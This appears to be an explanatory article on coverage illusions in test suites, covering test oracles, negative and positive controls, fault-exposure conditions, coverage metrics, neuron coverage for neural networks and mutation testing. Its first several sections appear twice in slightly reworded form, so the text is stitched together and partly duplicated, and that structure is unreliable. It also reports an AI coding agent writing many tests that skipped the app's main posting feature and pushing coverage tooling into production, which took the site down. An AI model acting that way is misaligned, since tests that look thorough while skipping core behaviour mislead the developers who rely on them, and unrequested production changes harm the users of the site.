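# Coverage illusions in test suites and negative-control sets

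## What a passing check can show

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software and compare what it does with what it should do. Programmers run one before they release anything important. Similarly, AI developers score their models on benchmarks, and mathematicians check proofs with software. Each of these procedures examines a limited list of things that somebody chose. A *coverage illusion* is the mistake of taking a pass as evidence about behaviour that the procedure never examined.

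*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a case from an air traffic control simulator. Controllers sometimes tell an aircraft to hold, which means flying a racetrack-shaped loop over a fixed point on the map. One simulated aircraft flew a stable loop of the right shape 8.5 nautical miles away from its point and never crossed it. The code passed both its ordinary tests and a second suite dedicated to holding patterns. The tests in the second suite checked only the order in which the aircraft flew the legs of the loop, not the aircraft's position.

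### Checks, oracles and controls

A *check* is any procedure that returns yes or no for a case. A test suite is a check on programs, where yes means the program passes.

An *oracle* is the part of a test that decides whether an output is right. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, count any human or machine that makes this decision, so a person reading a printout is an oracle too. An oracle that detects crashes is trivial to build, but some others are very hard. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, remark that the easiest way to find out whether a file system works is to compare it with another one that does.

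*Coverage* is the share of listed items that a set of tests exercises. The items are usually lines of code or branches (the alternative paths a program can take at a decision point). A suite could run every line of the simulator's holding code and still have no way to tell whether the position is correct, because coverage measures only which items the tests exercise.

The last two terms come from experimental science. A *negative control* is a case that the builders of a check know to lack what the check attests, so the check must not return yes for it. A *positive control* is a case that they know to have it, so the check must return yes. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, point out that scientists use these words loosely. For some of them a negative control is a group that gets no treatment, and for others it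 is a group that gets the standard treatment. Tying the definition to the meaning of a yes removes the ambiguity, and the same definition then fits checks that otherwise have little in common:

| Check | What a yes attests | Negative control | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program is correct | A broken program | A correct program |
| Lie detector | The speaker is lying | An honest answer | A lie |
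| Proof checker | The proof is valid | An invalid proof | A valid proof |

The lie detector row is confusing because a yes from the detector is an alarm, so its negative control is an honest answer, even though that sounds like the good case. A yes to a case that lacks the property is a *false acceptance* (for a detector, a false alarm), and a no to a case that has it is a *false rejection*. Proof checkers need controls too, because they are also programs. Lean, a widely used one, had a bug in its core in July 2026.

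### Four conditions for exposing a fault

Testers distinguish a *fault*, which is a mistake in the code, from an *error*, which is a wrong internal state such as a variable with the wrong value, and from a *failure*, which is wrong behaviour that someone outside the program can see. A fault can sit in a program for years without causing a failure. George Mason University's *Lecture 14 Ch1Revisited* lists four conditions that must all hold before a test exposes one:

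1. Reachability: the test runs the faulty code.
2. Infection: the program's internal state becomes wrong.
3. Propagation: the error spreads to the output or the final state.
4. Revealability: the oracle examines a part of the output or state that is wrong.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) uses a small function to show how the first two can fail. The function should return the median of three numbers x, y and z, but one line assigns y to the result instead of x. The program reaches that line only when x is smaller than z and at least as large as y. Given 1, 2, 3, it never reaches the line and correctly returns 2. Given 3, 3, 5, it runs the line but still returns the correct answer, because x and y are both 3. Given 2, 1, 3, it returns 1, and the test fails. This is the only one of the paper's six tests that exposes the fault. Four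 of the other five together run every line that the full set runs, so a programmer could remove the failing test without reducing line coverage.

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) reports a fault that failed at the third condition. An AI coding agent wrote an operating system from scratch, along with the compiler and other tools that build it. These tools mishandled one kind of multiplication, so programs computed wrong positions in arrays. A test that stored values in an array and read them back still passed, because both steps used the same wrong formula and the two errors cancelled. The fault surfaced only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had filled in, so that the code writing the array and the code reading it had different authors.

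Errors also disappear in ordinary calculation. Suppose a line of code turns any value from 3 to 5 into a 1. If an earlier fault has produced a 4 instead of a 3, the result is still 1, and the fault affects nothing after that line. Abou Assi and colleagues traced errors through two Java programs and found that those that vanished did so after leaving the faulty function. In a larger set of programs, they found hidden errors more often in tests that exercise a lot of the program than in tests of small parts.

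This seems to count against testing whole systems, which is exactly what Monperrus recommends. I think the two findings fit together, though.

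## What a passing check can show

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software and compare what it does with what it should do. Programmers run one before they release anything important. Similarly, AI developers score their models on benchmarks, and mathematicians check proofs with proof-checking programs. Each procedure examines only a limited list of things that somebody chose. A *coverage illusion* is the mistake of taking a pass as evidence about behaviour that the procedure never examined.

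*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a case from an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft told to hold should fly a racetrack-shaped loop over a fixed point. One simulated aircraft flew a stable loop of the right shape 8.5 nautical miles away from its point and never crossed it. The ordinary tests for that code passed, and so did a second suite written specifically for holding patterns. The second suite tested only the order in which the aircraft flew the legs of the loop, not its position.

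### Checks, oracles and controls

A *check* is any procedure that returns yes or no for a case. A test suite is a check on programs, and a pass counts as a yes.

The *oracle* is the part of a test that decides whether an output is right. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, count any human or machine that makes this decision, so a person reading a printout is an oracle too. An oracle that detects a crash is trivial to build, but others are very hard. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, remark that the easiest way to find out whether a file system works is to compare it with another file system that does.

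*Coverage* is the share of listed items that a set of tests exercises. The items are usually lines of code or branches (the alternative paths a program can take at a decision point). A suite could run every line of the simulator's holding code and still have no oracle for position, because line coverage doesn't measure whether the tests check any results.

The last two terms come from experimental science. A *negative control* is a case that the builders of a check know to lack what the check attests, so the check must not return yes for it. A *positive control* is a case that they know to have it, so the check must return yes. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, point out that scientists use these words loosely. For some of them a negative control is a group that gets no treatment, and for others it is a group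 that gets the standard treatment. Tying the definition to the meaning of a yes removes the ambiguity, and the same definition then fits checks that otherwise have little in common:

| Check | What a yes attests | Negative control | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The program is correct | A broken program | A correct program |
| Lie detector | The speaker is lying | An honest answer | A lie |
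| Proof checker | The proof is valid | An invalid proof | A valid proof |

The lie detector row can be confusing because a yes is an alarm, so the negative control is an honest answer, which sounds like the good case. A yes to a case that lacks the property is a *false acceptance* (for a detector, a false alarm), and a no to a case that has it is a *false rejection*. Proof checkers need controls too, however reliable they look, because they are programs and can have bugs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, had a bug in July 2026 in its kernel, the small core that decides whether to accept a proof.

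### Four conditions for exposing a fault

Testers distinguish a *fault*, which is a mistake in the code, from an *error*, which is a wrong internal state such as a variable with the wrong value, and from a *failure*, which is wrong behaviour that someone outside the program can see. George Mason University's *Lecture 14 Ch1Revisited* lists four conditions that must all hold before a test exposes a fault:

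1. Reachability: the test runs the faulty code.
2. Infection: the program's internal state becomes wrong.
3. Propagation: the error spreads to the output or the final state.
4. Revealability: the oracle examines a part of the output or state that is wrong.

*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) gives a small function with a fault that a test can miss, either by not running the faulty line or by running it without changing the result. The function should return the median of three numbers x, y and z, but one line assigns y to the result where it should assign x. That line runs only when x is smaller than z and at least as large as y. Given 1, 2, 3, the function never reaches the line and correctly returns 2. Given 3, 3, 5, it runs the line, but x and y are both 3, so the wrong assignment has the same effect as the right one. Given 2, 1,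 3, it returns 1 instead of 2, and the test fails. This is the only one of the paper's six tests that exposes the fault, but four of the others together run every line that all six run, so a programmer could delete it without lowering line coverage.

*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) reports a fault that got as far as the third condition. An AI coding agent had written an operating system from scratch, along with the compiler and other tools that build it. These tools mishandled one kind of multiplication, so programs computed wrong positions in arrays. A test that stored values in an array and read them back still passed, because both steps used the same wrong formula and the errors cancelled. The fault surfaced only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had filled in.

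Errors also disappear in ordinary calculation. Suppose a line of code turns any value from 3 to 5 into a 1. If an earlier fault produced a 4 instead of a 3, the result is 1 either way, and the error goes no further. Abou Assi and colleagues traced such errors through two Java programs and found that the errors vanished after leaving the faulty function. In a larger set of programs, tests that exercised a lot of code hid errors more often than tests of small parts did.

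That finding is compatible with Monperrus's recommendation to test whole systems. A whole-system test reaches code that nobody thought to test separately. In TinyMonOS, no small test used one assembler command, and the fault in it appeared only when the machine failed to boot. The drawback is that an error in a whole-system test must pass through more of the system before anything compares it with the right answer.

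The misplaced aircraft met the first three conditions but failed the fourth, because no oracle examined its position. An oracle can also examine the right quantity and still miss the fault. Canedo deliberately changed a speed in the simulator from 230 to 200 knots, which made the turn radius, and so the width of the loop, 24% smaller. The width test allowed a deviation of 6% but still passed, because it calculated the expected width by calling the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed, so the measured and expected widths shrank together.

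Tests often miss an error because they don't check the values it affects. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) examined mutants (copies of a program, each with one deliberate change) that had passed every test. In 19% to 84% of these mutants, depending on the program, the error had spread far enough that one more comparison in an existing test would have caught it.

The four conditions developed in stages. Thompson, Richardson and Clarke (1993), in *An Information Flow Model of Fault Detection*, trace the idea to Larry Morell, who in 1984 described how a fault creates an error that then propagates, and to Jeff Offutt, who in 1988 made reaching the faulty statement a separate condition. Voas (1990) developed the account in a doctoral dissertation, *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with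 Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits the last condition, about the oracle, to Nan Li and Offutt, who had automated tests in mind.

Thompson and colleagues called it "very common" for faulty code to run without causing a failure. They add that if this were rare, a set of tests that ran every statement would catch most faults. Abou Assi and colleagues later measured how often it happens, using 395 real defects from Java projects. For every test that failed, about 60 passing tests had run the faulty code, and about 38 had also put the program into a wrong state. Those figures probably overstate the problem for faults in general, because the defects come from the projects' version histories, which seldom include faults that a programmer's tests catch within a minute.

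### Dijkstra's remark

The best-known statement about the limits of testing is the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's claim, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He draws this conclusion from the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users still need every possible product to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for.

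People often quote Dijkstra's remark without its context. He was arguing about a tester who treats the mechanism as a black box, supplying inputs and comparing outputs, and his remedy was to reason about its internal structure. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, a tester can still prove a function correct by running every input if the set of inputs is finite and, in practice, small.

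### How much a pass is worth

Most decisions about software don't require proof, and a pass can be good evidence without being conclusive. Groce and colleagues put the difficulty as a question: when a suite no longer finds any bugs, is the suite too weak, or is the software mostly correct? The answer depends on how often each kind of program would pass. The worth of a pass is a likelihood ratio:

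P(pass given sound) / P(pass given faulty)

Here "sound" means free of faults. Multiplying the odds of soundness before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

Suppose half of 1,000 programs are sound and half are faulty. A weak test suite passes 95% of the sound programs and 80% of the faulty ones, so 475 sound programs and 400 faulty ones pass. A program that passes therefore has a 54% chance of being sound, up from 50% before the test. A strong suite also passes 95% of the sound programs but only 5% of the faulty ones, so 475 sound programs and 25 faulty ones pass, and a program that passes has a 95% chance of being sound.

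The ratio is about 1.2 for the weak suite and 19 for the strong one. On the conventional scale that Grossmann reproduces, a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence and one between 10 and 30 is "strong". Yet both suites pass sound programs equally often, so a team that had run them only on working software could not tell them apart.

The four conditions explain how a suite ends up with a figure as bad as 80%. Suppose a check has a single test, and each condition holds two-thirds of the time when the ones before it hold. All four then hold with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, so the faulty program passes about 80% of the time. For it to pass only 5% of the time, each condition would have to hold nearly 99% of the time. Real suites contain many tests, which lowers the chance that a faulty program passes, but by much less if the tests all share a blind spot, as the holding-pattern tests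 did.

Bertolino and Strigini define a program's *testability* as the chance that a test will reject it if it is faulty. They warn against raising testability by making the program fail more readily when something inside it goes wrong. This makes a pass stronger evidence that the program is correct, but any fault that testing misses will do more damage in service. They prefer to improve the oracle, for example by having it examine the program's internal state as well as its output.

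They also object to judging a program by its test results alone, because two programs can have identical results even if there was much more reason to trust one of them from the start. In the example above, if only one program in ten is sound to begin with, a pass from the strong suite raises belief that the program is sound to 68%, well short of 95%.

The same arithmetic supports a milder version of Dijkstra's remark. The weak suite fails 25 of the sound programs and 100 of the faulty ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a program is sound from 50% to 20%, while a pass raises it only to 54%. A pass would prove a program sound only if every faulty program were certain to fail.

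### Why both kinds of control are needed

Negative controls estimate how often broken programs pass a test suite, which is the denominator of the ratio. They aren't enough on their own, even if passing a broken program seems worse than rejecting a working one. A suite that rejected every program would get every negative control right, but nobody could use it.

A less extreme case is easier to miss. Suppose a suite rejects 95% of broken programs, as the strong suite does, but also rejects 95% of sound ones. Its ratio is 0.05 divided by 0.05, which is 1, so a pass gives no evidence that a program is sound. Negative controls alone can't distinguish this suite from the strong one, but positive controls can, because they estimate how often sound programs pass. Positive controls alone can also mislead, since a check that always returns yes gets every one of them right.

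False rejections do happen. One script for TinyMonOS waited for a message that the machine prints when it starts, but the script connected after the message had been printed and timed out on a healthy machine. Monperrus recommends running each oracle once on a known good build, which amounts to a positive control.

Laboratory scientists routinely use both kinds of control. Hunter and colleagues describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that makes them harder to kill with antibiotics. Some wells on the test plate get no compound, so biofilm should grow there. If it didn't, every candidate compound would look like a success. Other wells get an antibiotic that completely prevents biofilm. If biofilm grew there anyway, a compound that worked might look useless.

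## Measuring what a test suite reaches

Programmers routinely measure reachability, the first of the four conditions. A coverage tool adds counters to a program, runs the test suite and reports which parts ran. The result depends heavily on what the tool counts as a part.

### Lines, branches, conditions and paths

*Line coverage*, also called statement coverage, is popular because it is quick to measure and easy to understand. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, call it one of the weaker forms of coverage.

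*Branch coverage*, also called decision coverage, is somewhat stricter. Suppose a banking program has an if-statement that charges a fee when an account is overdrawn and does nothing otherwise. One test with an overdrawn account runs every line but takes only one of the two branches. If the program wrongly charged everyone, that test would still pass.

A decision can also depend on several conditions. Suppose a machine should start only if its guard is closed and the operator presses a button, but the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". A test where both conditions hold and a test where neither holds cover both branches, and both tests pass, because "and" and "or" give the same result in those two cases. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. In this example, that requires a test with only the guard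 closed and another with only the button pressed. The faulty program starts the machine in both, so both tests fail. A decision with ten conditions usually needs 11 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination would take 1,024. The aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical software in an aircraft.

*Path coverage* is the share of complete routes through the program that the tests follow. Suppose a program has ten if-statements in a row, each of which runs some extra code when its condition is true, and the conditions can be true or false in any combination. Two tests, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, take all 20 branches. But a path is a series of ten choices, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, paths, and the two tests follow only two of them.

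| Coverage | Tests needed for 100% in this program |
|---|---|
| Line | 1 |
| Branch | 2 |
| MC/DC | 2, because each decision has only one condition |
| Path | 1,024 |

A fault can easily go undetected on the other 1,022 paths. Suppose a variable d starts at 1, the third if-statement sets it to 0, the seventh sets it back to 1, and the last line divides by d. When every condition is true, the seventh statement resets d before the division. When every condition is false, d never changes. The program crashes only when the third condition is true and the seventh is false. The other eight conditions can be anything, so 2^8, or 256, of the paths crash, which is a quarter of the total, despite 100% branch coverage.

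Each additional if-statement doubles the number of paths, and a loop with no limit on its repetitions makes it infinite. Full path coverage is therefore unachievable for most real programs.

### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

Inozemtseva and Holmes compared the coverage and effectiveness of 31,000 test suites for five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They built each suite by drawing tests at random from those the program's developers had written. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They defined a suite's effectiveness as the share of mutants it rejected.

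They calculated the share of mutants that a suite rejected in two ways, once out of all mutants and once out of only the mutants in code that the suite ran. The two measures can rank suites differently. Suppose suite A runs the code containing 50% of the mutants and rejects 80% of those, while suite B runs the code containing 60% and rejects 70% of those. B rejects more mutants overall (42% against 40%), but A more thoroughly tests the code it runs.

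Their correlation measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by effectiveness, 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Ignoring suite size, they found that τ was between 0.79 and 0.95 when effectiveness was the share of all mutants caught. When effectiveness was the share caught among only the mutants in code that ran, τ was between 0.50 and 0.84 in four of the programs and −0.35 in the fifth, the database HSQLDB. There, the suites with higher coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but caught few of the mutants in it.

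Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more mutants, so Inozemtseva and Holmes next compared only suites of the same size. This always lowered the correlation between coverage and mutant detection. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the correlations dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, the correlation between coverage and the share of all mutants caught fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Overall, the correlations for suites of the same size were low to moderate, and they concluded that developers shouldn't use coverage as a quality target.

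They also found that the three kinds of coverage they measured (statement, decision and modified condition, a close relative of MC/DC) ranked the suites almost identically. They suggest that the MC/DC requirement for aircraft may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. This goes further than their data allow, because even the developers' complete suites reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, so the experiment is weak evidence about suites that reach 100%.

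A second limitation is that Inozemtseva and Holmes left out every mutant that passed the developers' complete suite, because they assumed it behaved exactly like the original program. This removed up to 35% of the mutants, depending on the program. The experiment therefore included no faults that all of the developers' tests would miss, and those are the faults behind a coverage illusion.

### What controlling for size does

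Holmes later co-wrote a criticism of this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). It argues that comparing suites of equal size necessarily weakens the correlation, because coverage and size are so closely linked. If size completely determined coverage, suites of equal size would all have equal coverage, so coverage could not correlate with fault detection.

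A deeper problem is that holding the number of tests fixed may hide the benefit of coverage. Developers might write a test because they notice that some code has none, not because they want a certain number of tests, and the new test both enlarges the suite and helps it catch faults. If so, coverage improves fault detection by leading developers to add tests. Similarly, comparing only walks with the same number of steps would hide the extra energy that longer walks burn. Chen and colleagues claim only that the correlations can't rule out this causal explanation.

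They add a statistical objection. A suite either catches a particular fault or doesn't, and the Pearson correlation between a normally distributed score and a yes-or-no outcome can't reach 1. Its maximum is about 0.8 when half of the suites catch the fault, and 0.58 when 90% of them do. In the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect one particular fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23, so nearly every suite of that size catches the fault, whatever its other merits. This objection weakens studies that correlate a suite's score with the detection of single real faults. It applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite on thousands of mutants and used a rank correlation.

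Chen and colleagues also ran their own comparison on 231 real faults in Java programs. They built test suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it ran code that the earlier tests hadn't. On average, these suites were more likely to catch the fault than random suites of the same size. They were also at least as good as suites built to detect mutants, until no available test could add coverage. After that, choosing further tests by the mutants they detected worked best.

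Chen and colleagues took test suites that caught a fault and removed tests without reducing coverage. The smaller suites often missed the fault. The same could happen with the tests for the median function described earlier.

The two papers' findings are compatible. A developer deciding which test to write next benefits from picking one that runs new code. But someone comparing two finished suites of the same size, one with 70% coverage and the other with 80%, can't safely conclude that the second catches more faults.

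In *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015) provide some evidence from real bugs that test suites with higher coverage catch more bugs. They generated random tests for 67 bugs in HTTPClient, a networking library, and 92 in Rhino, a JavaScript engine. The correlation between line coverage and catching the bug was 0.57 in HTTPClient and 0.77 in Rhino, without controlling for test suite size. However, their tests had an unusually good oracle, because they compared the buggy program's output with the repaired program's. A developer testing new code has no repaired version to compare against.

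### What coverage is good for

Coverage is most reliable at showing which code never ran. If no test runs a function, the suite will miss every fault in it, however good the oracles are. Low coverage is therefore a definite warning, and the list of lines that never ran shows a programmer where to look. Even high coverage does not show whether the tests would detect faults in the code they run.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes a suite of 154 tests that the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote for a social app about music. Users of the app mainly search for an album, write something about it and submit a post. The suite had 33 tests for a feature called tour crews and 25 for song battles, but no test submitted a post through the app. The 11 tests in the file for posts only checked that pages appeared.

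The project's instructions told the agent to write a test for every new behaviour that users would see. After that rule was added, the agent wrote 113 more tests, but still none for posting. Meiklejohn attributes this to the agent testing whatever feature it had just built, since it had built posting weeks earlier. The rising number of tests felt like progress.

Meiklejohn eventually asked for a coverage report on the server. It showed 42% coverage of the code that handles users' requests, and 263 functions that never ran. That was a good reason to distrust the suite, but the report could still have missed the most important gap, which was that no test had ever filled in the form for creating a post and pressed submit. Many of the tests needed a post to work with, for example to like or bookmark it, and a helper function created one by calling the server directly. A coverage tool would therefore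 count the server's code for creating posts as covered. A list of the things users do would have exposed the gap more reliably than a list of functions.

The coverage tooling then took the site down. The agent had put part of it into the production server, and that code crashed on startup because it worked only in a build compiled to measure coverage. Tests of the coverage build could have run every line of that code without revealing the problem.

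### Neuron coverage

A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from line coverage. The code that runs a network is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions, so a single input can exercise nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which adapts a software testing method to networks, notes that ordinary coverage measures don't transfer to them straightforwardly.

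*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines its inputs into one number, its activation. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons with activation above t on at least one test) / (all neurons)

Testers usually rescale the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. For the same network and input, four neurons (67%) count as covered at an activation threshold of 0, but only one (17%) does at a threshold of 0.75.

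*DeepXplore* claimed that neuron coverage is a "significantly better metric than code coverage" for judging how comprehensively a network has been tested. One piece of evidence was that the full MNIST test set, 10,000 images of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Neuron coverage therefore at least varies between networks and test sets, which is an advantage over line coverage, but this doesn't establish that suites with higher neuron coverage find more faults.

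Much of the later research uses *adversarial examples*, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to give a wrong answer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes at finding faults probably came from the search for such examples and had little to do with high coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage more directly by modifying two standard attack methods so that they also activated more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites, with more than 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They then checked whether suites that covered more neurons fooled the networks more often, as they should if coverage is a good target. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make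 the images less natural, and 44 of the 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative. They warn against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage, though they don't call it useless.

Other researchers have tried finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including a version of MC/DC for networks. Another, k-multisection coverage, divides each neuron's range of activations into k sections and counts how many the tests reach.

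In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested old and new coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had a change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". Comparing the two copies separates the effect of an error from the effect of merely adding an unfamiliar input.

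The original inputs already activated every neuron in BERT at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% of them at 0.5, so further inputs could add almost no coverage. Across all the measures and models, inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless ones. Plain neuron coverage did best on models built like Llama-2 at a threshold of 0.75, where inputs that caused errors added 4.1 percentage points and harmless ones added 1.9. The measures were better at detecting variety. They tracked how diverse the inputs were in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly the inputs were spread across categories in 30.

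Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether adversarial examples should be used to judge coverage at all. A suite of only odd cases might find many faults while covering little of a network's normal behaviour, as can also happen with ordinary software tests. This is a reasonable defence of neuron coverage against the experiments by Harel-Canada and by Ren, which show only that it's a poor guide to adversarial errors, but it isn't evidence that neuron coverage is a good guide to other errors.

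Kim and colleagues criticize NLC, a leading successor from 2023 that measures how widely neurons' activations vary and how they vary together. If two tests give one neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the suite has grown. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop.

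As of late 2026, neuron coverage is somewhat useful for measuring variety, but there is little evidence that a test suite with a high score would expose a network's errors.

### Why a network has no list of parts

To make a program treat leap years differently, a programmer writes a branch for them. A program's branches are therefore a rough list of the cases its programmers thought of. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts all its weights together to improve its answers, and nobody writes down which neurons handle which case.

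Kim and colleagues point out that statements and branches are discrete, well-defined units, and that networks have no equivalent. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but an activation can take any value in a range, so someone has to choose the thresholds. The six-neuron example shows how much that choice can change the result.

Networks have the same problem as the ten if-statements, on a much larger scale. The smallest network that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested has 478 neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, there would be 2^478 possible patterns (more than 10^143), although many of them may never occur. Two tests that each activated a different half of the neurons would reach 100% neuron coverage after trying only two of these patterns.

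Researchers who study the inner workings of networks are looking for more meaningful units, because the concepts a network uses need not correspond to single neurons (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Many use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses the activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora and colleagues found that one common type of neuron in language models gives an equally sparse description, so individual neurons may be better units than many researchers had assumed.

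*Less is Enough* (2026) measures coverage by counting sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. It proves that this measure is exact, but this follows from the definition, since a feature counts as covered when the data activate it. The proof doesn't show that the list of features is complete. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from examples of the network's activity, so a behaviour that never occurs in those examples may have no feature of its own. A test set could then reach 100% coverage without triggering that behaviour.

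## Breaking the program on purpose to see whether the tests notice

A coverage report shows which code the tests ran, but not whether any test would fail if that code were wrong. The direct way to find out is to break the code and run the tests again. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the test suite on every copy. Inozemtseva and Holmes used such copies, called mutants, to score their test suites. A suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails on it; otherwise, the mutant survives.

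The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the *mutation operators*, which are rules for changing code. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used a common set: replace a constant, replace an operator such as + or <, change the condition of a branch, and delete a statement.
2. Generate the mutants by applying each rule wherever it fits, with one change per mutant.
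3. Run the suite on the original program, where every test must pass, and then on each mutant.
4. Sort the survivors by whether any test ran the changed line.
5. Discard *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original program on every input.
6. Divide the number of caught mutants by the number left after step 5. This is the mutation score.
7. Write tests that catch the remaining survivors.

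The programmer can use the sorting in step 4 to decide what to repair. If no test ran the changed line, the suite needs a test that does. If a test ran the line and still passed, the problem is in infection, propagation or the oracle, so the suite needs a different input or a stricter comparison.

### A worked example

An online shop charges 5 for shipping, but shipping is free on orders of 50 or more. The program sets the fee to 0 if the total is ≥ 50 and to 5 otherwise. One test checks that the fee is 5 for an order of 20, and another checks that it is 0 for an order of 80. The tests pass and together cover both branches.

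A tool now generates four mutants:

| Mutant | Fee at 20 (should be 5) | Fee at 80 (should be 0) | Result with two tests | Fee at 50 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ becomes > | 5 | 0 | Survives | 5 |
| 50 becomes 60 | 5 | 0 | Survives | 5 |
| ≥ becomes < | 0 | 5 | Caught | 5 |
| Fee of 5 becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | Caught | 0 |

The mutation score is 2 out of 4, or 50%, despite full branch coverage. Both surviving mutants charge shipping on an order of exactly 50, which should ship free. Adding a test at 50 catches both and raises the score to 100%.

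Unless a mutant is equivalent to the original program, it is a deliberate negative control, so the share of mutants that survive estimates how often a faulty program would pass the tests. With only the tests at 20 and 80, half the mutants survive, so even if sound programs always pass, a sound program is only twice as likely to pass as a faulty one. Researchers also mutate formal specifications for much the same reason.

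### Equivalent mutants

*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, gives a simple example of an equivalent mutant. A function finds the smaller of two numbers by returning a if a < b and b otherwise. One mutant changes < to ≤. The two versions take different branches only when a and b are equal, so they always return the same value. No test can or should catch this mutant, because it is correct, and using it as a negative control would wrongly label it as broken.

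No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because the problem is undecidable. People therefore have to sort them by hand, as Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) note in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* This makes a raw score hard to interpret. If a suite catches 80 of 100 mutants, its true score is 80% if none of the survivors is equivalent and 100% if they all are.

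Researchers handle equivalent mutants in different ways. *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) defines the score over non-equivalent mutants only. Just and colleagues left equivalent mutants in, which lowers every score but does no harm when comparing suites on the same mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes discarded every mutant that survived the developers' full test suite. A score of 85% in one paper may therefore mean something quite different from 85% in another.

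### Pseudo-tested methods

Running a suite on thousands of mutants takes a lot of computing time. A faster version, *extreme mutation*, deletes the whole body of one method at a time (a method is a named piece of a program that does one job). *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) points out that this needs far fewer mutants, because a program has far fewer methods than instructions. If the method should return a value, the tool makes it return a fixed one, such as true and then false. A method is *pseudo-tested* if the tests run it but none fails on any of its altered versions.

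Increment's *Testing beyond coverage* (2021) describes a method called ensureCapacity in Apache Commons Collections, a popular Java library. The method enlarges a lookup table when it gets too full. The library's test suite calls it more than 11,000 times across 925 tests, but no test fails if a programmer deletes the method's entire body. The table probably still gives the right answers without it, only more slowly, and the tests don't check speed.

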